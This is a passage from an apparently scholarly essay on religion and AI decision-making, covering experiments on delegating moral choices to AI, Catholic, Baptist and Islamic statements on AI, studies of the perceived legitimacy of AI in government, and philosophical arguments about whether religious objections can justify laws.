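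However, privacy doesn't explain why religious people ask chatbots more than others do. If it did, religious people would probably be more afraid of being judged, and Zheng et al. found no link between religious practice and fear of negative judgement. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving believers the same answer to a moral question from a chatbot or a priest, in private or during a service, and as a suggestion or a ruling.

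### From advice to delegation

Zheng et al. do not claim that people who ask AI for moral advice will follow that advice, let alone allow the AI to decide. Their main result could even suggest less willingness to delegate. Someone who asks a friend, a sister, a priest and a chatbot about the same dilemma has four opinions to weigh, and may be less likely to let any one adviser make the choice.

In a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* based on work with Nora Szech, Hüholt (2026) reports two experiments on delegating a real moral decision. The 5,639 participants faced a choice between two donations by the researchers, either $5 for a mosquito net to protect a child from malaria or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Before choosing, half could hand the decision to an AI and the other half to another participant. Anyone who did so would not learn the outcome and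 could not reverse it. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

In the first experiment, with about 800 people, mostly students in Germany, 17 percent delegated the decision when offered an AI and 7 percent when offered a human. In the second, with about 900 Germans and 3,900 Americans, the figures were 28 and 18 percent. People were more willing to delegate to the AI, but most kept the decision themselves either way. The human was an anonymous stranger with no particular expertise, and a religious participant might have preferred her own pastor to both.

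Hüholt argues that AI helps people avoid responsibility. In the second experiment, half of the participants faced a real donation and half an imaginary one. Participants delegated to AI more often when the donation was real (30 percent versus 26 percent) and to a human less often (16 percent versus 21 percent). Those who could delegate to AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 versus 2.63 out of 5). Hüholt thinks they talked themselves into trusting the AI so that they could pass on the decision with a clear conscience.

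The reasons participants gave in the first experiment fit this account less well. Of those who delegated to AI, 44 percent said it would make a better decision, and only 19 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, the figures were 4 and 44 percent. People may not admit to avoiding responsibility, or even notice they are doing it. But some may have expected an AI to compare two charities better than a stranger would.

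Neither experiment can show whether religious people delegate more, because participants were asked about their sex, age, education and, in the US, ethnicity, but not their religion. Religious people might delegate more if being used to seeking guidance makes it easier to let someone or something else decide. They might delegate less if they expect to answer to God for their choices and don't feel that handing one to a machine relieves them of responsibility.

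Also asking participants how willing they were to delegate to a stranger could have settled the matter. Suppose half of the participants were religious, and religious people were 10 points more willing than others to delegate to AI but no more willing to delegate to a stranger. Detecting this would take about 2,200 people, fewer than half the number in the second experiment.

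## Religious institutions in the politics of AI

Churches and councils of religious scholars have published plenty of guidance on which decisions people may hand to machines, and since 2025 several have lobbied governments about AI law. Catholic and evangelical leaders agree that only humans can bear moral responsibility, but they differ over which decisions humans must therefore make themselves. They have written much more about war, medicine and ministry than about benefit claims or prison sentences.

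### The Vatican's case for human responsibility

The most detailed Catholic text on AI is *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note that two Vatican departments issued on 28 January 2025 with the approval of Pope Francis. Its argument starts from human worth, which it grounds in the image of God rather than in skills or achievements, so an unconscious patient keeps her full dignity.

The Vatican argues that only humans are moral agents, because only they act freely, follow a conscience and accept the consequences of what they do. Pope Francis said that a machine can make a technical choice by applying criteria or statistics, but that only humans can decide "in their hearts". In the Vatican's view, people who follow an AI's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated. It therefore wants a human to bear ultimate responsibility for every decision that involves AI, and the law to hold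 organisations accountable for how they use it.

This argument doesn't by itself rule out delegation. A hospital could let an AI system choose treatments and accept full blame for its mistakes, as it does for faulty equipment. The Vatican needs a further premise to forbid that, and gives one in its passage on medicine. It says doctors owe patients the use of their own skill and intelligence in reaching ethically sound choices, so decisions about treatment "should never be delegated to AI". Because the rule rests on a duty, it would hold even if the AI made fewer mistakes than doctors. A critic could reply that some patients would then die because doctors kept the decision, and the Vatican doesn't address those deaths in the passage.

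The Vatican objects just as firmly to weapons that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. It repeats Francis's call for a ban on their use and his principle that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." It also argues that such weapons make wars easier to start and could set off an arms race.

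The Vatican rejects using AI to ration medical treatment mainly by cost or efficiency. Its objection is more to the criterion than to AI, and would apply equally to a committee of doctors who used the same one.

The Vatican is more hesitant about algorithms that judge people by their past behaviour. Quoting Francis, it urges caution about delegating such judgements but doesn't forbid it. It warns that the data may reflect prejudice, and that an algorithm may leave no room for mercy or for the hope that people can change. These concerns are relevant to parole, credit and some welfare decisions, though the Vatican doesn't discuss those cases individually.

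The Vatican welcomes uses of AI such as helping with diagnosis, identifying people in need, forecasting extreme weather and giving students immediate feedback. In most of these, software informs a human who then decides. The cases are harder when the AI decides and a human can reverse the result, as when the US Department of Veterans Affairs automatically grants some survivors' claims. Because granting a claim denies nobody mercy, the Vatican's objections seem to apply mainly to automated refusals.

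The Vatican also warns against depending too heavily on AI, but it offers no test for when a human has really made a decision. British law at least requires the human's involvement to be "meaningful".

### Pope Leo XIV

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution. According to Jones's *God, Humanity and AI* (2025), Leo XIV told the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, that AI should serve as a tool for the good of human beings and should not diminish or replace them. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity"), came out in May 2026 and urged the world to "disarm" AI, according to a report on the US Catholic bishops' conference website (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). An encyclical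 is a papal letter on doctrine or morals, and it carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments.

Pope Leo XIV's later statements have been more about power. In August 2026 he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and warned of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). He had spoken of an "A.I. pause" long before the idea caused a public commotion in September, according to *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026).

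Leo has increasingly asked who will enforce the principles. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* describes the Vatican's calls for international cooperation in July 2026. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that on 30 October he told a gathering of AI researchers and experts that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican had assigned this task to every level of society, from individual users and families to international organisations. Leo's emphasis on institutions goes further, but it concerns who should govern AI more than which decisions AI may make.

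### Evangelicals and Southern Baptists

American evangelicals published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* almost six years before *Antiqua et Nova*. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, led the work. About 65 evangelical leaders initially endorsed the statement, according to Christianity Today (2019), including J. D. Greear, then the convention's president.

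"Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" accepts that AI can inform people's moral decisions but denies that humans can hand over their accountability to it. It also holds that AI should never receive the authority to govern, which it says God gave to humans alone. These principles would allow an AI to advise a judge. It is less clear whether they would allow one to decide benefit claims, because the statement doesn't define governing authority, and a benefits office applies rules that humans have made.

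The signatories of the ERLC's evangelical statement on AI are more permissive than the Vatican about force. In the articles summarised in ERLC's *What just happened?*, they accept AI in policing, intelligence and surveillance, provided nobody uses it to dehumanise or harm people. They also accept it in war, subject to love of neighbour and the principles of just war, but deny that anyone can delegate moral guilt to a machine. The full statement requires human oversight or review of lethal action. An officer could meet that condition by supervising a system that selects its own targets, whereas the Vatican wants a human to make the choice to kill.

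In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting in New Orleans passed a resolution titled *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They expected these technologies to surpass human ability in particular ways but argued that human worth doesn't depend on ability. They called on civic, industry and government leaders to develop, regulate and use AI "with the utmost care and discernment" but didn't name any decision that a human must make.

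Southern Baptist leaders were much more specific about their own work in the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), from the convention's publisher, Lifeway Christian Resources. The statement allows ministers to use AI with care for brainstorming, research, writing and editing. They must check what it produces and should tell colleagues and the congregation when they use it. AI may also help missionaries, but it must never replace counselling, personal discipleship or mentoring. The leaders reason that God calls people to care for one another in person and that a machine can't experience salvation.

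Southern Baptist leaders have therefore set stricter limits on AI in pastoral care than on the state's use of it. A church that followed both documents could accept software that helps police investigate a teenager but refuse to let a chatbot counsel him. These positions are consistent if the church objects to AI replacing relationships and not to machines judging people. Strong religious resistance to AI in church need not extend to courts and welfare offices.

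Other Protestants have set different priorities. Resolution D017 of the Episcopal Church (2024), written for the church's governing convention, calls for regulation of generative AI in the military, policing and any other use of force. It would also have a church committee raise the ethics of AI with companies in which the church invests. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists an experimental German Protestant service with an AI-generated sermon. Southern Baptist leaders would presumably regard such a sermon as outsourcing a minister's calling.

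### Islamic jurists and other traditions

The central Islamic legal text on AI is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The academy is a council of jurists who specialise in fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence), and it belongs to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, whose members are mostly Muslim-majority states. When the jurists considered AI at a meeting in Doha from 4 to 8 May 2025, they reviewed their earlier rulings on smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and on prayer led by telephone, radio or television. They therefore treated AI partly as another technology that can come between believers and the people they do business or pray with.

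ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, wrote the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority. Fifty-three member countries approved it in March 2025. Its supporters argue that existing international charters don't fully reflect Islamic values. Because governments approved the charter and a state agency that promotes AI co-wrote it, it represents official policy at least as much as religious opinion.

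Islamic law separates advice from decision, which bears on delegation to AI. A mufti, a scholar qualified to give legal opinions, issues a fatwa, which the person who asked for it need not follow, while a judge's ruling binds the parties. Classical jurists expect a mufti to have upright character as well as learning. A chatbot may have been trained on more legal texts than any scholar has read, but it has no conduct by which to judge its character, so it could not be a mufti under the classical rules. A scholar could still use it to find and compare opinions. A Muslim who accepts this reasoning would probably object even more to an AI judge, because its rulings would be binding.

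No single authority speaks for all Jews, Hindus or Buddhists, and much of their published work on AI comes from particular movements or joint projects. Jones mentions Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI. He also describes proposals that Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, put to an interfaith council in Istanbul in 2025. Gong wanted religious groups to help people understand that AI can't be God, to use it as a tool for good, and to champion AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy. He also worried that a small group of developers would set AI's moral compass alone. This objection concerns whose values a system follows, so religious people might drop it if their own communities had a say.

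### Letters, declarations and a defeated moratorium

Religious groups in the United States have had their clearest political success on AI in defending state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on such laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Faith leaders calling themselves "Logos and Sofia" opposed it in an open letter to Senate leaders. Jones reports that the group included the National Association of Evangelicals, a Latino evangelical coalition and an organisation of Mormon women. Christian conservatives and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also campaigned to remove the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it.

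It is hard to judge how much the churches contributed. State attorneys general and several Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, because it would have overridden their states' laws. Jones is an advocate who wants religious groups to do more about AI, so he may overstate their influence. The near-unanimous vote also makes it unlikely that any one group was decisive. But religious conservatives may have made it easier for Republican senators to oppose a measure the technology industry wanted.

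In May 2025, Samuel Rodriguez, of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, and Johnnie Moore, of the Congress of Christian Leaders, led a group of evangelicals in sending another letter, this time to Trump. They supported AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They raised no general objection to AI in medicine, and would accept powerful AI if it could be controlled. A diagnostic system that a hospital understood and could switch off might satisfy them, but it would not satisfy the Vatican if it also chose the treatment.

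Some of the same conservatives had economic and family concerns. *A Future for the Family*, a 2025 statement in the religious magazine *First Things*, called for technology that dignifies work and strengthens households. Its signatories included Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, and Albert Mohler, a Southern Baptist seminary president whom Lifeway lists among supporters of the Brentwood Statement. The US Catholic bishops wrote to congressional leaders the same year. Their letter covered family life, labour, healthcare, education, civic life, warfare, energy and the environment, according to the USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*.

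Christian and Jewish leaders signed a *Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* in Rome on 23 October 2025, at a summit hosted by the American Security Foundation. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the leaders want developers to preserve human dignity, prevent harm and keep AI under human control. Signatories included Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, an organisation that promotes harmony between Christianity and science. In Nigeria, a coalition of Muslim and Christian leaders has campaigned on similar ideas. Such broad terms make agreement between religions easier, but "human control" could mean that a person approves each decision or only that someone can shut the system down.

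Church leaders have also met executives from Google, LinkedIn and other firms for nearly a decade through the Vatican's Minerva Dialogues. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. These contacts may lead developers to consider the pope's arguments. They also let a company associate itself with the Church's moral authority, whether or not it changes its products.

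Nearly all this activity concerns the regulation of AI rather than its use in government. Campaigners against the moratorium wanted states to remain free to regulate. Their success left states able to pass laws on automated welfare or medical decisions, but didn't commit any state to doing so. A believer could support all these letters and still be willing to let software decide her benefit claim.

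### Whether leaders speak for members

The Southern Baptist documents show how much a leader's claim to represent members can vary in strength. Delegates from local churches, called messengers, voted for the 2023 resolution, although such resolutions don't bind the churches. The Brentwood Statement came from pastors, professors and officials whom Lifeway invited to its headquarters in April 2026. It does cite Lifeway Research's finding that most Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

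The Baptist ministry statement on AI advises ministers neither to embrace the technology uncritically nor to reject it. According to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026), 10 percent of US Protestant pastors use AI regularly, 32 percent are experimenting with it, and 18 percent are waiting for better examples of how it could help. Another 18 percent avoid it on purpose and 20 percent ignore it, so nearly two in five are not engaging with it as the statement recommends. The survey covers Protestant pastors in general, and Southern Baptist pastors may differ.

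Among churchgoers, 28 percent were not concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 11 percent were unsure. Some members are also more willing than their leaders to use AI in spiritual life. In Barna's polls, about half of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, which is hard to reconcile with the Southern Baptist view that nobody can automate disciple-making.

For Catholics, official teaching is even harder to compare with attitudes to AI. In Kozak and Fel's survey, students who practised their religion regularly, many of them probably Catholic, trusted AI more than those who did not, but they answered before *Antiqua et Nova* appeared. In Pew's 2025 survey, adults in Italy and Brazil were much more concerned about AI than adults in Mexico, although Catholicism is the largest religion in all three countries. Papal teaching is the same in each, so other influences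 must account for much of that difference.

Catholics have long disagreed with official teaching on other subjects, and most American Catholics reject the Church's ban on artificial contraception. Many may not know its teaching on AI. A useful survey would ask Catholics whether an AI should ever make the final decision about a patient's treatment, whether they know the Vatican's answer, and how often they attend Mass. If regular attenders agreed with the Vatican more than other Catholics did, but only when they knew its position, that would suggest the teaching had influenced them. Such a survey is hard to find, so politicians who receive a letter from a religious leader have little evidence of how many votes it represents.

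### Which religion opposes AI most

Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who has studied religious responses to AI for ten years, writes in *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope* that people often ask her this question and that it is never possible to answer it. She argues that "Rejection is a spectrum", ranging from violent opposition and talk of demonic influence to practical criticisms that many non-religious people share. In her view, every believer can find their own lines of dissent. She describes her own position as mixed, since she objects to AI's environmental impact and its use of authors' work without permission, but accepts that some people find it very useful.

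Religious enthusiasm for AI varies just as much. Some clergy hope AI will take over administration and give them more time with people. Some users come to believe that a chatbot is a spiritual being, and Singler describes a small community formed around a goddess whom its members claim to find in language models. Institutions can misjudge the technology too. A Catholic website launched an AI priest that recommended baptising babies in Gatorade before the site demoted it.

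The official documents support Singler's point about the spectrum, because a ranking of religions by their opposition to AI would depend on which decision AI would be making. The Vatican is stricter about weapons than the evangelical signatories of 2019. Southern Baptist leaders name specific pastoral tasks that AI must not take over but no medical ones, whereas the Vatican forbids AI to decide on treatment.

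Singler goes too far in saying that the question can never have an answer. Her evidence comes from long observation of religious groups, which is good at revealing variety but can't measure how common each view is. Researchers could ask large samples of Catholics, Baptists and Muslims in one country whether an AI should decide on withdrawing a ventilator, and find that one group was less willing on average. Mantello and colleagues found a tentative ordering of this kind among students in Japan, with Muslims the most negative about AI managers, but their estimates were too uncertain to confirm it. Even a firm ordering would hold only for that decision and that country, and many people in the most willing group would still refuse.

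## Democratic legitimacy and the durability of AI rules

A government that lets software decide benefit claims needs people to accept the decisions, including people who object on religious grounds. It also needs its rules about such software to last. Religious opposition could threaten both, but only if religion affects how legitimate people find AI decisions, which researchers have rarely tested in experiments.

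### What people accept and what they ought to accept

In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which means that people accept a decision or rule as binding, from prescriptive legitimacy, which means that they ought to accept it. He illustrates the prescriptive sense with the Gospel verse about giving back to Caesar what is Caesar's. The verse implies a duty to obey, which in Engel's reading assumes that Caesar is a rightful ruler and not a robber.

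Legitimacy can mean that people accept a decision or that they have good reason to, and a decision can have one without the other. If a benefits office used biased software that claimants had never heard of, they might accept its decisions without good reason. Another office might apply a just law carefully and still face public distrust. Kiss and Rosa-García found that people in more democratic countries accept AI less. One possible reason is that people under opaque governments get used to unexplained decisions. If so, high acceptance in an authoritarian country is poor evidence that its AI decisions deserve acceptance.

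### Three sources of legitimacy for a benefit claim

Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from having a say, from throughput legitimacy, which comes from fair procedure, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. A veteran's claim for disability benefit raises a different question about each.

Input legitimacy depends on whether anyone the voters chose has authorised software to decide the claim. According to Engel, German constitutional law requires parliament to authorise any interference with freedom or property by statute, and officials who exercise state power must owe their appointment to a chain of decisions that leads back to parliament. Software holds no office, so a German lawyer could object to an AI that decides alone without relying on religious arguments. The agency might reply that a properly appointed minister adopted the system.

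Choosing an AI system can also introduce values that no voter chose. Engel and his colleagues gave four large language models a triage dilemma in which saving five patients requires sacrificing one who would otherwise survive. Three were willing to sacrifice the one patient, while Claude was very hesitant. A hospital authority that picked one of these models to allocate treatment would also be picking an answer to that dilemma.

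Throughput legitimacy depends on how the office reached its decision. The office should read the veteran's evidence, apply the published criteria, give reasons and allow an appeal. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), an agency's authority depends on lawful, reasoned and transparent decisions, public participation and review, so accuracy is necessary but not enough. *Fair governance with humans and machines* cites research in which people's sense of fair treatment shaped both the perceived legitimacy of government and compliance with the law.

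The output legitimacy of veterans' benefits depends on whether eligible veterans get the right amount without a long wait. Dong and colleagues tested how people weigh speed against mistakes in a US study of 987 adults, separate from their UK survey. Participants read that public servants took eight weeks to process a welfare claim, while an AI program was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5 to 30 percent more claims. Both the time saved and the extra mistakes affected whether people wanted the AI to decide.

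People may value having a say partly because they expect it to bring better results. In a laboratory experiment that Engel describes, participants earned money and paid 30 percent of it in tax, which went to charity. They could pay extra for a system that gave them influence over which of ten organisations received the money. They paid more for systems that gave them more influence, and were also more honest about their tax. But most participants correctly expected others to choose charities that they themselves liked, so Engel concludes that they wanted a say to get their preferred outcome. If religious objectors are similar, consulting them will do little to reconcile them to a decision they oppose.

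### Experiments on AI in public decisions

In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich gave 572 members of a German online panel a short text about the annual budget of the European Union (EU). Some read that EU politicians decided the budget, others that an AI system decided it alone, and others that the AI proposed a budget which politicians then passed. Participants rated the process on five-point scales. The table shows how much lower they rated each process involving AI than the one in which politicians decided alone.

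| | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fair and appropriate process (throughput) | −0.35 | No detectable difference |
| Achieving the EU's goals (output) | −0.22 | No detectable difference |
| Accepting the budget (output) | −0.35 | No detectable difference |

All participants saw the same chart of how the EU spends its money. Those who read that an AI had decided alone were less willing to accept the budget, so they were reacting to who made the decision, not to the spending. The politicians were a low standard for comparison, scoring only 1.90 out of 5 for giving people a say. The participants were volunteers, nearly 60 percent had a higher education, and they answered before most people had used a capable AI system.

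Starke and Lünich later tested another process in which an AI makes proposals and humans decide. *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment on where to build wind turbines, with 1,205 Germans chosen to match the population by age, gender and education. Some read that an AI had proposed the sites, using data that included how far local people accepted wind power, while others read that a citizens' council had. Public officials made the final decision in both versions. Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on having a say, but saw no difference in fairness or results.

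The comparison put the AI at a disadvantage, because a citizens' council exists to let people participate. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might be smaller if the AI were compared with an ordinary planning office. They also told half of the participants that energy supply was a matter of national security, but this made no detectable difference to how legitimate either process seemed. Appeals to urgency may therefore do little to persuade people who dislike AI in government.

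In the UK experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, 1,198 people read about tax administration, welfare approval and bail decisions. Average trust in government was 3.21 on a seven-point scale when officials did the work, and 3.71 when an AI did routine tasks more efficiently. But people's sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 4.5. It reached 5.43 among people who also read that officials would come to depend on the AI and lose the ability to do the work. Of those who read about this or another risk, such as the difficulty of challenging the AI's decisions, between 66 and 71 percent wanted the state to use less AI.

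Efficiency can therefore strengthen output legitimacy even while people feel they have less of a say. The fall in trust when participants read about the risks is less informative, because each of those texts described a serious fault in the AI, while the text about human officials described current practice and had no comparable passage about delay or prejudice.

Studies of criminal justice have had mixed results. In two experiments in Japan, each with more than 1,700 participants, people passing sentence in fictional murder trials did not defer more to a human judge's opinion than to an AI's. The AI only advised participants, who chose the sentence themselves. In a survey experiment in Switzerland, 793 students gave their views on whether an AI should be allowed to decide criminal cases. Socially oriented students were particularly sceptical, so values can affect people's views of an AI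 judge.

### The missing test of religion

The argument that religiosity weakens the legitimacy of AI government needs evidence that AI reduces perceived legitimacy more among religious people than among others. Neither the analyses of the two German experiments nor the main analysis by Wuttke and colleagues included religion. It is hard to find an experiment that varies whether a human or an AI makes a public decision and then compares the effect between more and less religious people.

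Existing samples would also be too small to detect a difference between religious and non-religious people. In the wind-power experiment, using AI lowered the sense of having a say by about 0.24 standard deviations. If the true drop were 0.32 among religious people and 0.16 among the rest, with half of the sample in each group, a study would need about 4,900 participants to detect the difference reliably, four times as many as Lünich and colleagues had.

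The closest evidence is about human judges. According to *Faith in the Court* (2024), a judge's religious characteristics affect how legitimate people think a ruling is. The researchers varied a judge's religious orientation and ruling in a hypothetical case about the separation of church and state, expecting people to suspect bias in a judge from a religious group other than their own. An AI judge belongs to no religion, so members of a minority faith might think it fairer than a judge from the majority. They might also distrust it as an outsider built by secular engineers.

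Without such a test, the main evidence is survey differences in trust and worry, which are small and conflicting. They are also an imperfect guide to acceptance, because a person can worry about AI in general and still accept a particular decision as binding. People also judge an AI's verdict partly by whether they agree with it, so a believer's view of a system could change with its rulings.

### Whether a religious objection can justify a law

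Even if many religious people rejected AI judges, a legislature would have to decide whether their objection justified a law that bound everyone. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a state may use its coercive power only under a constitution whose essential parts all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. On fundamental questions, he concluded, officials and citizens should be able to offer "public reasons", which people of other faiths, or none, could accept. He later accepted that people could bring religious arguments into politics at any time if they eventually offered public reasons too.

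Rawls's argument rests on respect for the person the law coerces. An atheist defendant who wanted an AI judge, perhaps because she feared a human judge's prejudice, would have no reason of her own to accept a ban based only on scripture. Rawls applied the requirement to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, which would surely include criminal trials but less clearly include software that checks the arithmetic on a benefit form.

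The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives religious reasons a larger role. In public debate, he argues, believers may give religious reasons even if they cannot find secular ones, and non-believers should help to translate them. Parliaments and courts, however, must justify their decisions in language that everyone can understand. A bishop could tell a newspaper that only a creature made in God's image should judge another, but a court could not give this as its reason for overturning an AI's ruling.

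Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, rejects the restriction on citizens altogether. He argues that many believers think they have a duty to base their political choices on their faith, so asking them to set it aside burdens them more than it does secular citizens. He also doubts that there is any set of political principles that all reasonable people accept. He says believers should argue civilly, obey the law and aim at justice, but may vote for religious reasons alone.

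A danger of Wolterstorff's position is that a religious majority could ban AI diagnosis for everyone, including atheists whose lives it would have saved. But his doubt about shared principles also applies to the secular case against AI judges. The claim that everyone has a right to a human judge rests on a view of human dignity that a strict utilitarian, who cares only about total welfare, would reject if AI judges made fewer mistakes.

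Gerald Gaus and other philosophers propose that a law is justified if every citizen has some good reason to accept it, even if the reasons differ. A right to a human decision might pass this test. A Catholic could support it because only humans bear moral responsibility, a civil liberties lawyer because software errors are hard to challenge, and a trade unionist because it keeps caseworkers in their jobs. A total ban on AI decisions would fail if some citizens had good reason to prefer the AI.

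### Restating the objection to a machine judge

The religious objection is easiest to restate in shared terms as a demand for accountability. Someone who sends a person to prison should be able to answer for it, and a machine cannot. The Vatican already makes part of its case this way when it asks for laws that hold organisations responsible for their use of AI. Secular theorists also have concerns about delegation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* argues that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI systems would harm political legitimacy.

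Many Americans also hold a secular belief that resembles the religious objection. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, by Dreksler, Caviola and their colleagues, reports a survey on which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel and perceive from its own point of view. Of the members of the public who gave an answer, 65 percent thought an AI would need subjective experience to be a fair judge, compared with 40 percent for a teacher. Among AI researchers, 35 percent thought so for a judge. An AI that judged fairly without feelings would refute this belief, but not a belief about human standing.

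A government could also meet the accountability objection by making the agency liable for every mistake and naming an official who answers for the system. Advice from an algorithm doesn't seem to let judges escape blame. In two preregistered experiments on three representative US samples, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no support for the predicted shifts in blame, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm.

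If a government made these changes and a believer still objected to the AI judge, accountability was not her only reason. She might think that only God and those God has authorised may condemn a person, and no liability law can meet that objection. If she had argued only from accountability, her opponents could repeal any law she had won once the liability rules were good enough, and the public would never have heard her religious objection.

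If a believer's objection to AI judges can't be restated in terms that don't depend on her faith, Rawls would not let it justify a ban for everyone. It could still justify exempting her, because an exemption doesn't force an atheist to accept her theology. The state would grant it to protect freedom of conscience, a reason that people of any faith or none can share. But only a ban would satisfy a believer who thinks it wrong for a machine to condemn anyone, including people who don't mind.

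### Religiosity and support for AI rules

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults about AI systems with subjective experience, which most respondents thought did not yet exist. Sixty-six percent wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while 31 percent supported a ban and 41 percent opposed one. Support for both regulation and a ban was higher among more religious respondents, after adjusting for age, gender, political views and use of AI.

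More right-wing respondents were less in favour of immediate regulation, while religion was associated with more support for it, even though religious people are often conservative. A similar tension may help to explain why religious conservatives in the United States campaigned against other Republicans' proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

The result is tentative. The analysis was exploratory, and Dreksler and colleagues published the size of the associations only in charts. Each person answered seven of the fourteen statements, chosen at random, so only about 400 people answered each one. If religiosity had no link with any of the fourteen, chance would still produce at least one significant association about half the time. Among the 582 AI researchers in the survey, the more religious ones were more in favour of governments encouraging such systems. Religiosity may therefore mean something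 different among people who build AI.

Similar results for ordinary AI rules, such as those covering benefit software or medical diagnosis, are hard to find. The finding may not carry over to them because, unlike a machine that feels, software that sorts disability claims doesn't raise questions about souls or about humans creating new beings. In Palm and colleagues' survey, also in May 2024, Americans who were more religious worried slightly more about AI but were no less supportive of developing it.

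### How long AI rules last

A rule is politically durable if it can survive changes of government, public opinion and circumstance. Some rules about AI decisions have changed quickly for reasons that had little to do with religion. The White House budget office's Memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, required US agencies to consult the public, notify people and offer human consideration and remedies when AI contributed to an adverse decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites these requirements as conditions of legitimacy that regulators have begun to put into rules. The memorandum also required agencies to let people opt out of AI in favour of a human where practicable.

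The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025. The new version kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the general opt-out, which had lasted about a year and would have helped religious objectors most. The UK also loosened a protection it had inherited from the EU when it moved to a more permissive law on automated decisions in February 2026.

US funding for research on embryonic stem cells shows how a rule can change when a religious divide becomes a party divide. Scientists obtain these cells by destroying human embryos a few days old. The Catholic Church and many evangelicals regard this as killing, while patients' groups and most scientists hoped for new treatments. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Congress voted to lift the limit in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills. President Obama removed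 the limit by executive order in March 2009, seven weeks after taking office.

A related rule lasted much longer. Since 1996 Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending bills that bars federal money for research that destroys embryos. The clause survived Obama's order because his administration interpreted it as allowing research on cells that others had already extracted with private money. In 2010 a judge disagreed and briefly halted the funding, but an appeals court sided with the administration the next year. Opponents of embryo research kept a law that spared them from paying for the destruction of embryos, and scientists could still work on the cells.

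Rawls would have called this a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts while neither side is strong enough to break it. He contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different beliefs support the same rule, each for their own moral reasons. The example of the Catholic, the lawyer and the trade unionist suggests that a right to a human decision could attract that kind of support. It might then survive a change of government better than a president's order would.

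The comparison with stem cells fails in several respects. Opponents of embryonic stem cell research wanted to protect a third party, the embryo, while people who object to an AI judge are usually concerned about the defendant or about who has the right to judge. Rules on AI with subjective experience come closer to the embryo case, because those systems might deserve protection. Religious teaching on embryos was also more definite than it is on AI. Attitudes toward stem cell research followed party lines, but Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about AI in 2025. Religious differences over AI are small and inconsistent.

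Delegation may also be harder to reverse than a research funding policy. Laboratories could apply for grants again within months of Obama's order. A later government could repeal a law that permits automated decisions, but the benefits agency might no longer have enough caseworkers to manage without the software. Objectors who lost one election might therefore win the next and still be unable to restore human decisions.

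### What governments could offer objectors

Governments can accommodate people who object to AI decisions in several ways. None is meant only for religious people, and each helps some objectors more than others.

| Response | What it offers a religious objector | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Right to a human decision | A person decides her claim, whatever her reason for asking | Trained staff, and slower decisions |
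| Human oversight of AI | A person can overrule the AI in anyone's case | Reviewers' time; little protection if they approve everything |
| Conscience opt-out | Recognition of her belief, and a human decision for her | Officials must judge sincerity or let everyone opt out |
| Citizens' assembly | A say before the government adopts a system | Time and money, with no guarantee that she will persuade anyone |

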